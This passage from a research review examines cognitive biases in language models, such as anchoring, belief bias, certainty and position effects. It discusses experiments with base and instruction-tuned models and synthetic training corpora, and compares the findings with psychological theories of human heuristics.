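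Jones and Steinhardt also found errors that do seem to come from an output prior. When asked for a function that squares a sum, Codex squared the numbers and then added them, which is probably the more common calculation. Jones and Steinhardt modelled this test on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind easily. Here, a human-like heuristic and an output prior would give the same answer.

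### Why the same push moves some answers further

Comparing logits with and without the anchor cancels the prior, but comparing probabilities does not, because the same shift in logits changes fewer answers when the model already strongly favours one, as with loss wording. If a question has two possible answers, 27 and 49, and an anchor adds one logit to 49, the change in its probability depends on how far 49 was behind 27 without the anchor.

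| Logits by which 49 trails 27 | Probability of 49, control | Probability of 49, anchored | Rise in expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 0.6 |

The anchor has the same strength in every row, but the expected answer moves almost eight times as far in the first row as in the last. The prior partly determines which row a question falls into. A common number such as 30 might start with a probability closer to the leading answer's than 29 does, and so appear to be a stronger anchor even if both anchors have the same strength.

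This could also explain part of the mismatch that Owusu and colleagues found between their two measures of anchoring. Their logit difference would fall by exactly one in every row of the table, while the expected answer moves by 0.6 to 5.1, depending on the row.

### Confidence and susceptibility

Owusu and Feldman find that confident models resist anchors whether their answers are right or wrong. The table predicts this, since an anchor's effect depends on how far it trails the leading answer. For this reason, Owusu and colleagues describe anchoring as a failure of robustness, not simply a gap in knowledge.

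The conversion from logits to probabilities may not fully explain why confident models resist anchors, because the anchor could also change the logits less when a model is confident. A network might compare the anchor with its own estimate and give the anchor less weight when that estimate is precise, which would be closer to a heuristic. To test this, researchers could group questions by the model's confidence without an anchor and measure how much the anchor changes the logits in each group. If the change is the same size in all groups, the conversion explains the resistance. If it shrinks as confidence grows, something in the network is discounting the anchor.

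Instruction tuning complicates the comparison between models. In the multiple-choice experiments, tuning Qwen2.5-7B roughly tripled the effect of high anchors on the logit difference but increased the shift in the expected answer by only half. Tuning Llama-3.1-8B more than quadrupled the effect on the logit difference but reduced the shift in the expected answer by almost half.

A simple explanation is that tuning stretches all the differences between logits, which would fit the concentrated distributions that Ansari measured. Suppose it multiplies them by three. If the anchor trails another answer by four and gets a push of one, tuning turns these into a gap of twelve and a push of three, and the anchor's probability stays close to zero. If the two answers start level, the same push raises the anchor's probability from 50 to 95 percent after tuning, compared with 73 percent before. Tuning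 would then make a model's answers harder to shift on questions where one answer is clearly ahead and easier to shift on the others. Checking this requires only the logits of the base and tuned models on the same questions.

### Believable conclusions are also common sentences

People mostly write things they think are true, so "all labradors are dogs" resembles far more training text than "all labradors are cats". A test that compares believable and unbelievable conclusions therefore usually compares common and rare sentences too.

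How much answer frequency matters depends on the task. A model completing a syllogism outputs the conclusion itself, so an output prior can directly favour the believable word. This might be enough to explain the interference that Kim and colleagues saw when they replaced letters with words. A model judging an argument answers "valid" or "invalid" whatever the conclusion is about. A general preference for "valid" therefore cancels out in the content effect that Bertolazzi and colleagues used, at least in the logits, and Lampinen and colleagues still found belief bias after correcting for such a preference.

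Frequency could still influence judgements through the input, if the model responds to a conclusion's familiarity instead of its truth and so is more likely to answer "valid" when the conclusion is familiar. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input had some effect on accuracy, although less than the probability of the output.

An argument about invented creatures with nonsense names has no believable or familiar conclusion, so it tests how well a model reasons from form alone and whether it favours one answer. If belief bias disappears with nonsense words, the content must have caused it, but this doesn't show whether the model was responding to the truth of the conclusion or to how common it was. Training a model on nonsense words is a different kind of experiment because it changes the model as well as the test.

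To separate truth from frequency, the test needs false statements that are as common as true ones, and true statements that are as rare as false ones:

| | Common in text | Rare in text |
|---|---|---|
| True | All labradors are dogs | All aardwolves are hyenas |
| False | All bats are blind | All aardwolves are parrots |

With the same logical form in all four cells, a model that responds to truth should accept the conclusion about hyenas more readily than the one about bats, while a model that responds to familiarity should do the reverse. Because the model might treat "bats are blind" as true, researchers would first have to ask it whether each statement is true, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did. They should also measure frequency by counting in an open collection of training text, such as the one Shao and colleagues used, because the model's own probability for a sentence may already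 reflect what it has learned about whether the sentence is true. No published study of belief bias appears to have matched its conclusions for frequency in this way.

Negative conclusions are an easier way to check one kind of familiarity, the association between words. "No labradors are dogs" is false, but it pairs the same words as the true statement that labradors are dogs. "No labradors are cats" is true, but its words are less closely associated. If a model mainly responds to associated words, its belief bias should reverse for negative conclusions, so that it accepts false ones more often than true ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues built their arguments from all 64 pairs of premises, many of which support negative conclusions, so their existing results might be enough to test this.

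## Training experiments: where the biases come from

Nearly every experiment so far used finished models. A model's architecture, its training text and usually a round of instruction tuning together shape its weights, so the possible causes of a bias are hard to separate in a finished model. To find out whether something in the training causes a bias, researchers have to change it, keep everything else the same, retrain the model and see whether the bias changes.

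Pretraining a large model costs too much for most research groups, so some have rerun only the last stage of a large model's training, and others have trained small models from scratch on artificial data. Nobody appears to have altered the pretraining text of a large model and then measured its cognitive biases.

### What instruction tuning brings out

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. One test measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to prefer a sure gain to a risky one that is worth more on average. The control offers a choice between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The treatment multiplies both chances by four, to 80 and 100 percent. The $4,000 option has the higher expected value both times, so a model that switches to the $3,000 option when it becomes certain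 shows the bias.

The belief bias test compared arguments about real things with arguments about nonsense words. Each score in the table is the share of answers that fit the bias in the treatment group minus the share in the control group. Where a cell has three numbers, the third is for a model also trained on human ratings of its answers.

| Bias | GPT-3: base, then two tuned versions | T5: base, tuned | Mistral-7B: base, tuned |
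|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00, 0.19, 0.21 | -0.03, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.03, 0.39 | 0.05, 0.31 |

Every score rose with instruction tuning, though some increases were not statistically significant. This could suggest that tuning creates the biases, perhaps because people wrote many of the example answers.

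But a base model may have a bias that a test doesn't reveal. When choosing between products, the base GPT-3 model almost always picked the last option, so the product details could hardly affect its choice. Adding a few sample questions to the start of the prompt raised base Mistral-7B's certainty score from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without them. The other base models stayed near zero even with sample questions, so Mistral may be an exception. Itzhak and colleagues left open whether the biases came from pretraining, tuning or both.

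### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues addressed that question in a 2025 study, using a method they call cross-tuning. They chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose official tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of mostly conversations, and T5's had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned a version of each base model on each collection. If the instruction data determined the biases, models tuned on the same collection should have similar biases, whatever their base model.

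To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the additional weights. This gave 12 models. They measured 32 biases: the 30 from Malberg and colleagues, the certainty effect and belief bias.

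The table shows five of the 32, averaged over the three seeds. The last two columns give the scores of the official tuned models.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Official OLMo | Official Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | -0.20 | -0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | -0.32 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
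| Loss aversion | 0.19 | -0.09 | 0.17 | -0.02 | -0.02 | -0.04 |
| Status-quo bias | -0.23 | 0.01 | -0.02 | 0.19 | -0.04 | 0.86 |

Framing and belief bias clearly follow the base model. Anchoring does too, but the differences are close to 0.088, the threshold below which the researchers treat two scores as the same. Loss aversion follows the instruction data instead, but a few of the 32 biases would probably do that by chance, and the official OLMo model, also tuned on Tulu-2, shows no loss aversion.

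Some biases depend heavily on the random seed. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 differed only in the seed, yet their status-quo scores were -0.53, -0.44 and +0.27. Averaging over seeds helps, but the averages correlate only moderately with the scores of the official models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). For framing, the two official models score about the same, so the large gap between the cross-tuned OLMo and T5 models may partly reflect the tuning method, which uses less compute.

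To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked which way of grouping the points fits better. The silhouette score measures this. For each model, a is its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The average over all models is 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and about 0 when the grouping is meaningless. A second version of the calculation uses about 6,000 scores per model, one for each test scenario.

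| What describes each model | Grouped by base model | Grouped by instruction data | Grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bias scores | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| About 6,000 scenario scores | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Scenario scores, six models by other developers | 0.096 | 0.014 | -0.001 |

The base model is the better predictor in every row, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low: a model is only about 10 percent closer to models with the same base than to the rest. In the second row, grouping by instruction data was also significantly better than chance, so the instruction data had some effect.

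Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. However, the two models they compare, OLMo and T5, differ in architecture, size and training objective as well as in training text. OLMo is a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters that learned to predict the next token. T5 has 11 billion parameters and an encoder that reads the whole input in both directions, and it learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Any of these differences could explain why the models' biases differ, so the experiment can't show that the text is responsible.

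The six models in the last row of the table partly address this. Three started from Llama-2-7B and three from Mistral-7B, which are the same size and have similar architectures. Their developers had tuned them on Tulu-2 or another set of conversations. The base model again mattered more, and differences in architecture are a less likely reason. Six models are too few to be sure, though. They can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best division can't beat 95 percent of random ones, the researchers' threshold for significance.

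The two studies by Itzhak and colleagues are more compatible than their titles suggest. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.00 on the certainty effect and 0.04 and 0.00 on the two belief-bias measures. After tuning, its belief-bias scores were -0.32 for valid arguments and +0.53 for invalid ones. The biases appeared during tuning, but the base model largely determined which ones appeared. The 2025 study calls the base model's contribution a latent bias, but the experiment doesn't show what this bias consists of.

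*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) traces biases to particular training examples. It uses Olmo-3-7B, whose developers published the base model, the instruction data and the whole training procedure. The researchers built 4,442 families of prompts, each from a real tuning example that contains the word "random". They can check whether a preference in the tuned model already existed in the base model, and look up the examples that might have introduced it. Proving that those examples introduced the preference would require retuning the model without them.

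### Position effects from lists of random nouns

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns instead of human prose. They used tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model has to output every word in any order, so all positions matter equally. In the running span task, it has to output only the last n words, with n varying at random between 1 and 7. If every n is equally likely, the task always requires the last word, requires the seventh from the end in one trial out of seven, and never requires anything earlier. A combined task requires both outputs.

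Models trained on free recall got nearly every word right, regardless of its position in the list. They showed primacy in the order of recall, tending to start with the first word and continue in sequence, although the training answers were shuffled and so did not reward this order. The preference might still be slight. If all 64 words are almost equally probable first answers and the model always outputs the most probable one, a small preference for the beginning of the list is enough to make it start there every time.

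Models trained on the running span task favoured the last words, as expected, since those were the only ones they had to recall. After training on both tasks, the two GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Llama still made hardly any mistakes, but it now started recalling from either end of the list.

To find out what primacy depends on, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and carries forward a running summary, showed strong primacy, with nearly perfect recall of the first words. T5, whose encoder lets every word draw on the words before and after it, was equally likely to start recall from any position and recalled all positions about equally well. So primacy seems to require a network that reads in order, as the proofs about causal masking would suggest,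 but it doesn't require a transformer. T5 differs from the other networks in other ways too, so a version with a causal mask in its encoder would better isolate the cause.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested whether attention sinks help produce primacy. They disrupted attention in the layers of the trained models where the first token received more than 80 percent of a head's attention on average. In free recall, performance fell across the whole list, most of all for the first word. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U shape. Performance on the running span task fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant.

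This suggests that sinks matter when a model has to search a whole list. But recalling a few recent words is also easier, so a network might manage it whatever the damage. A control in GPT-2 Small is evidence against this explanation, although the researchers ran it on free recall, not on the running span task. Disrupting attention at the first position harmed recall across the whole list, while disrupting it at any other position harmed recall of that word and its neighbours.

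The same pattern appeared in a task closer to predicting text. The models saw a list of random symbols, then a short stretch copied from it, and had to predict the symbols that came next. When the stretch was equally likely to come from anywhere in the list, or came mostly from its end, accuracy was close to perfect. When the training mixed the two kinds of question, the U shape returned, again much weaker in Llama. When the stretch could come from anywhere in the list, the control in GPT-2 Small gave the same result as in free recall.

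These results show that a model can produce the U-shaped curve seen in people without training on human text, memories or judgements. Ordinary text may still contribute to the curve in ordinary models. Salvatore and colleagues interpret the U shape as an adaptation to the information a model must retrieve during training. Predicting natural text may require a similar mixture of recent and distant information, but they did not measure whether it does. Researchers could estimate this by deleting earlier passages at various distances and measuring how much a model's next-word predictions worsen.

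The experiment also has no bearing on belief bias or framing, which depend on what words mean.

### Training on arithmetic alone

Human choices about money depart from expected value in regular ways. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, asked whether a network could acquire similar tendencies from sums. They trained Arithmetic-GPT, a transformer with about 10 million parameters, on one million equations such as

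30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93

Each equation adds or subtracts two products of a value and a probability, which is the calculation a rational agent needs to compare two gambles. Replacing the probability with a discount factor gives the calculation for intertemporal choice, the choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later.

The researchers varied how often different numbers appeared. In the uniform corpus, all probabilities from 0 to 1 and all values from 0 to 300 were equally common. The ecological corpus used frequencies based on real-world data. Its probabilities followed a distribution fitted to the phrases English speakers use for probability, with about 60 percent below 0.1 or above 0.9. Its values followed the sizes of debits from British bank accounts, where small amounts are far more common than large ones. The researchers also made a damaged version of each corpus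 in which half the answers had the wrong sign.

Arithmetic-GPT doesn't choose between options, so Zhu and colleagues used a regression to predict people's choices from its embeddings, the activations in its last layer. They froze the network, gave it the sums for each option in an experiment on people, and recorded the embeddings. They then fitted the regression to how often people chose each option. The regression has 960 inputs, 320 for each of the two options and 320 for the difference between them, which is enough to fit a small dataset almost regardless of what the network learned. The table therefore gives results for choice problems left out of the fitting. Each figure is the percentage of the variance in people's choices that the model explains.

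| Source of the predictions | 13,006 gambles | 270 gambles | 4,794 choices over time | 9,853 choices over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological | 57.7 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 83.7 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform | 56.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological, damaged | 38.5 | 33.6 | 55.3 | 68.3 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 33.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, reading text | 54.0 | 35.0 | 52.7 | 89.9 |
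| Small network trained on human choices | 62.3 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 84.9 |

Arithmetic-GPT did at least as well as Llama on three of the four datasets, although it was not trained on any text. The probabilities Llama gave to the options were much less predictive than its embeddings, explaining between 3 and 14 percent of the variance.

Prospect theory, the standard psychological account of choice under risk, explained 51.5 percent of the variance on the larger set of gambles and 54.2 percent on the smaller one. These figures come from the same data used to fit the theory, but it has only a handful of parameters, so it would probably do almost as well on new problems. If so, Arithmetic-GPT explains more of the variance than prospect theory on the larger set but no more on the smaller one.

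The distribution of numbers in the training arithmetic had a small effect, and it mattered far less than learning to do the arithmetic correctly. On the larger set of gambles, the ecological corpus gave results 1.3 points higher than the uniform one. When Zhu and colleagues tried nine combinations of distributions for probabilities and values, results on those gambles ranged from 55.5 to 57.7 percent. For the larger set of choices over time, the best-performing values were even more skewed towards small amounts than the ecological ones.

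The distribution had a clearer effect on the network's internal scales. When Zhu and colleagues reduced each embedding to a single number, the ecological model's scales were curved in the way prospect theory describes, with compressed differences between middling probabilities and between large amounts. Its scale was also 1.4 times as steep for losses as for gains, compared with about 2.25 times in people. The uniform model's scales were less like people's. Changing the frequencies therefore changed the scales, which supports Cacioli's suggestion that number lines in language models are compressed because small numbers are common in text.

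Zhu and colleagues show that training on arithmetic alone can produce representations from which human choices are easy to predict. They take this to suggest that cognitive biases in language models may need no natural language. That goes too far, because the regression is fitted to human choices. The results don't show whether a model with those representations would make biased choices itself.

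Similar corpora could test where anchoring comes from. Researchers could put an extra number before every equation, related to the answer in one corpus and random in the other, and train a network on each. If an irrelevant number then shifted the answers of only the network trained on related numbers, anchoring would be a learned habit of using nearby numbers as clues. If it shifted the answers of both, the architecture would be a more likely source. The experiment would need little computing power, since Zhu and colleagues trained Arithmetic-GPT on a single consumer graphics card.

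### Removing the content effect with nonsense words

Training can also show how hard a bias is to remove. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) fine-tuned base versions of Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3 8B on syllogisms made from 4,000 nonsense words. Each question gave two premises and nine possible conclusions, one of which was "Nothing follows". Every pass through the data included one example of each of the 64 pairs of premises, with different words each time. They then tested the models on syllogisms about real things, including valid ones with false conclusions.

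After fine-tuning, the models had perfect or near-perfect accuracy, and believability no longer affected their answers. Putting five solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning did not remove the content effect, even when the examples had the same form as the question. It also did not teach the models when to answer "Nothing follows".

The models may not have learned to reason from form in general, because the test used the same 64 pairs of premises as the training, and a model could have learned the right answer for each pair. With three or four premises, their accuracy fell more steeply than that of models given examples in the prompt, though it remained much higher. The test also had no invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so it could measure the effect of believability only on valid arguments.

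The result is also compatible with cross-tuning, where general instruction data left the pattern of biases mostly intact, while a few thousand words of practice on one task removed one bias from that task. A bias can come from pretraining and still be easy to remove, so removing it is weak evidence about its origin. A more informative experiment would fine-tune a second group of models on syllogisms about real things, in which every valid argument has a true conclusion. If their content effect grew, that would show that pairing validity with truth can teach a model to confuse the two.

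### Do sound arguments teach the wrong lesson?

Ordinary text may already contain such a pairing. Bertolazzi and colleagues, in the later paper that found the overlap between validity and plausibility, conjecture that the overlap comes from training data. A valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion. Writers mostly argue from premises they believe, so models may see few valid arguments with false premises and come to treat truth as a sign of validity.

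Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of the valid arguments in a model's training text have true conclusions, but only 50 percent of the invalid ones do. By Bayes' rule, a true conclusion should raise the log odds that an argument is valid by ln(0.95/0.50) ≈ 0.6, and a false one should lower them by ln(0.50/0.05) ≈ 2.3. A model might learn these adjustments from the text.

The shift is almost four times as large for false conclusions. A model that learned this would often reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and only occasionally accept invalid arguments with believable ones. Nine of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested made this pattern of errors. The conjecture therefore explains the difference between models and the students Evans and colleagues tested better than a general claim that models copy human bias does. But the proportions are invented, and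 nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

A model could also learn to associate the word "valid" with truth from everyday English, where people call a point "valid" when they agree with it. This simpler explanation could hold even if the model never read a formal argument. Counting sound arguments in the training text would not distinguish between the two explanations.

A synthetic corpus could describe an invented world, with categories such as "wugs" and "blickets", and repeat its facts often enough for a model to learn them. It would also contain arguments about these categories, half of them valid, each followed by a made-up word for "valid" or "invalid". Researchers would train identical networks on three versions of the corpus that differ only in how truth and validity are correlated.

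| Corpus | Valid arguments with true conclusions | Invalid arguments with true conclusions | Shift towards "valid" from a true conclusion | Shift towards "valid" from a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth goes with validity | 90% | 10% | +2.2 | -2.2 |
| Truth and validity unrelated | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Truth goes against validity | 10% | 90% | -2.2 | +2.2 |

In every version, half the conclusions are true, so false statements are equally common across the three. If the conjecture is right, the networks' content effect should be positive for the first corpus, near zero for the second and negative for the third. The similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors should change in the same way. A negative content effect would be the most convincing result, because neither the architecture nor a general preference for "yes" would produce one. If all three networks had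 the same positive content effect, the conjecture would be wrong, at least for networks of that kind.

Success would show that text of this sort can cause belief bias, but not that ordinary text did. To test that, researchers would need to alter real prose. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes a way to do this with less compute for social biases such as stereotypes, using small models trained on BabyLM, a corpus meant to resemble the language children encounter. The corpus covers many of the same sensitive topics as the training text of BERT, a much-studied older model, in similar proportions, but has a higher share of toxic sentences. Researchers could add valid arguments with false premises to such a corpus and then measure belief bias. But a small model may never learn to judge arguments at all. Even GPT-2 Medium, trained on far more text, was unreliable at completing most of the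 valid forms.

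## Comparison with theories of human heuristics

Whether a model shares a human heuristic depends on how that heuristic works in people, which psychologists often disagree about. Their theories propose different steps between a question and a biased answer. Researchers can predict what a network that took each set of steps would look like inside, then compare those predictions with what they find in the model.

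### Anchoring: adjusting, retrieving or repeating

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust too little. Epley and Gilovich, who looked for the cause of the shortfall in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), proposed that people stop once they reach a value that seems plausible. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a formula, which in its simplest form is

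adjustment = number of steps completed × size of each step

The longer people adjust their estimate, the more steps they take. Someone who starts from an anchor of 2,500 fjords, moves down 300 at a time and would normally stop at 1,600 answers 2,200 if interrupted after one step. People in a hurry should therefore give answers closer to the anchor.

Röseler and colleagues found no such effect in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number half or twice the true length. Estimates after high anchors were 1,567 km longer on average than estimates after low ones, but a two-minute limit didn't make this gap significantly larger. The limit cut the median response time from 266 to 124 seconds, yet both groups reported about the same time pressure, so the study may not have been a strong test. Simmons et al. (2010)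 had concluded that people do adjust from anchors they are given, and that uncertainty about the direction to adjust makes the adjustment hard to detect.

If a network adjusted its estimate away from an anchor, the estimate would be close to the anchor in the middle layers and move away from it in later ones. Researchers could test this by converting the residual stream to logits after each layer, as if that layer were the last. None of the anchoring experiments described so far did this, and knowing which layers or heads carry the anchor's effect doesn't reveal what the estimate is there. The theory also fits a single pass through a network badly, because the number of layers is fixed and the network can't stop when it reaches a plausible value. It fits written reasoning better, since a model can write a series of estimates and stop after any of them.

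Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect*, proposed a different theory, now known as selective accessibility. In this theory, someone who considers whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords looks for reasons it might have about that many, and those reasons then come to mind more easily when they estimate the number. The theory has done badly in recent tests. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its main findings. Bahník, in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, had people compare a target with an anchor and then name an example from the target's category. He found that the anchor did not activate examples associated with its value.

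If a network worked this way, it would retrieve different facts from stored knowledge after a high anchor than after a low one. Researchers could easily adapt Bahník's test by asking a model whether the average new car costs more or less than $150,000, then asking it to name a car and checking whether luxury brands become more probable. Even if luxury brands did become more probable, the theory would not explain why a slot machine's number shifts a model's estimate, since that prompt gives the model no reason to compare the number with the answer.

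*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) reports that irrelevant numbers affect people's estimates even without a request to compare the number with the answer, as long as people pay enough attention to it. One explanation is number priming, in which seeing a number makes it and similar numbers come to mind more easily. The equivalent in a network would be a mechanism that raises the logits of the anchor's tokens, whatever the number refers to. Attention heads that copy tokens could do this. Llama-2-7B's answers stayed close to 65 for five very different groups of countries, which looks like the result of such copying.

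When an anchor and an answer are in different units, repeating the anchor's numeral and responding to the quantity it represents can have opposite effects on the answer. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, used this to separate the two effects in people. They analysed 835 people's estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds. Everyone except a control group had first estimated an elephant's weight, and some also said which animal was heavier.

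| Task before estimating the giraffe's weight | Average estimate (pounds) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,131 |
| Estimate the elephant's weight in pounds | 1,488 |
| Estimate the elephant's weight in tons | 1,065 |
| Estimate it in pounds, then compare the animals | 1,593 |
| Estimate it in tons, then compare the animals | 1,588 |

The median estimate for the elephant was 3 tons, and people who compared the animals gave estimates for the giraffe 40 percent higher than the control group's. If people were only repeating numerals, the 3 should have lowered their estimates. Without the comparison, the elephant had an effect only when the units matched. In another experiment, people estimated a wolf's weight (a median of 100 pounds) and compared it with a giraffe's. They then gave lower estimates of the giraffe's height than the control group did, 16.5 feet against 19.8. Number priming again predicts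 the reverse, because 100 is far above the giraffe's actual height in feet.

None of the anchoring experiments on models described so far separated numerals from quantities in this way. Two groups have already traced anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the elephant questions would be a good test for it. If its estimates fell after "3 tons", it would be repeating numerals. If they rose, researchers could check whether the same components carry the anchor's effect in both tons and pounds.

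A fourth theory, scale distortion, predicts that the anchor changes how large other numbers seem. According to Harris and Speekenbrink, its proponents argue that 1,000 pounds seems heavier to people after they consider 5 pounds, so a lower number is enough to express the same impression. Probes could test this directly in a network by checking whether the activations for 1,000 are further along the magnitude direction after a small anchor than after a large one.

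### Belief bias: reasoning or willingness to say "valid"

Dual-process theories attribute belief bias to a quick, intuitive response to the conclusion, which slower, deliberate reasoning sometimes overrides. If a network worked this way, we would expect one set of components to respond to believability and another to assess the argument and be able to suppress the first. Models show much less bias when they reason in writing, which fits the theory. The vectors for validity and plausibility fit it less well, because they overlap even when models reason in writing.

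Lampinen and colleagues argue that producing both belief-biased and logical answers doesn't require two systems. A few worked examples took Chinchilla from heavily biased to nearly perfect on their sentence-completion task, and a simple instruction also reduced the bias. They suggest that a single network may have learned to arbitrate between a believable answer and a logical one, depending on the context. They also found that models were less confident on syllogisms that people took longer to judge, even after controlling for the type of argument and whether the answer was right. Dual-process theory would explain people's delay as deliberation, but a single process with two closely matched answers could also be slow, so this correlation doesn't help choose between the two accounts.

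In the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason by imagining a situation in which the premises are true, drawing a conclusion from it, and then looking for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. If they look less hard when the conclusion is believable, they will miss counterexamples. Only invalid arguments have counterexamples, which would explain why, in the study by Evans and colleagues, believability affected students most when the arguments were invalid.

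A network that reasoned with mental models would need to represent particular situations, such as a pine that is not an evergreen, and do more work when a conclusion is unbelievable. Nobody appears to have looked for such representations. The syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium matches and suppresses repeated terms, which doesn't require representing a situation. A network can't add layers when a conclusion is unbelievable, but a model that reasons in writing can write more. Researchers could test the theory by comparing how much such a model writes for believable and unbelievable conclusions with the same logical form.

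Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that believability doesn't affect the quality of people's reasoning at all. On their account, it only makes people more willing to answer "valid". We can picture each argument as having some apparent strength, which a person compares with a threshold:

answer "valid" if strength > threshold

A believable conclusion lowers the threshold for accepting an argument. This resembles the sum in which stored knowledge adds a fixed amount to the logit of "valid", whatever the premises contribute. If argument strength varies about equally among valid and invalid arguments, believability should raise the log odds of accepting both by about the same amount. The table shows these increases. I calculated them from the percentages that Evans and colleagues report for students and Bertolazzi and colleagues report for models without chain of thought. The table omits the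 four models that accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion, because their log odds would be infinite.

| Who judged the arguments | Rise for valid arguments | Rise for invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first experiment | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Students, second experiment | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Students, third experiment | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0 | 0.7 |
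| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Believability had a larger effect on invalid arguments than on valid ones in all three student experiments, whereas it had a larger effect on valid arguments in all six models. The individual figures are imprecise, especially where a model was right about 99 percent of the time, but the direction is consistent within each group. The response-bias account can fit the student results if apparent strength varies more among valid arguments than among invalid ones, because the same change in threshold then changes the log odds less for valid arguments. It would need the opposite assumption to fit the model results.

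These models don't reproduce the students' bias in detail, although other models came closer. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and three of their five models were less sensitive to logic when the conclusion was believable. The other two, Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2, did not show this effect. The two groups of researchers used different arguments and different models, and either could explain the different results.

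The response-bias account is easier to test on a model than on a person. Dube and colleagues had to infer the strength of arguments from people's confidence ratings. With a model, researchers could compute the logit of "valid" minus the logit of "invalid" for every argument, plot the distributions for all four kinds of argument, and see whether believability only shifts them or also brings valid and invalid arguments closer together. The account also predicts that believability affects the choice of word late in the network and leaves the representation of validity unchanged. A "yes" component shared by the validity and plausibility vectors would fit that prediction.

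### Position effects: useful positions or repeated words

Rational analysis explains a behaviour as a good solution to a problem in the environment. It explains recency by the fact that people often need recent information again soon. Salvatore and colleagues cite work showing that the curve of human forgetting resembles patterns in news articles, emails and social media posts. They also cite a theoretical analysis of free recall in which starting with the first items is the best strategy when every item matters equally.

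If a model's position effects are adaptations of this kind, they should change with the information it is trained to retrieve. This was largely true of the small networks trained on lists of nouns, where the shape of the effect depended on which words they had to recall.

The rehearsal theory of primacy describes a process in which people repeat the early words of a list to themselves while hearing the later ones, which gives the early words more practice. We might expect a network that rehearsed to process the early words again as later words arrived. A decoder-only transformer can't revise its activations for an early word after computing them, because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. The nearest equivalent to rehearsal is that later tokens can attend to the early word repeatedly, without changing its activations. The networks trained on noun lists still showed primacy,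 so primacy doesn't require rehearsal. Rehearsal could still cause primacy in people, since they can't reread the list as a transformer can.

### Framing: curved values or associated words

Prospect theory is the leading account of framing effects in people. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life or dollar matters less than the one before. With commonly used estimates, and leaving out the theory's treatment of probabilities, the value of an outcome is

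value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

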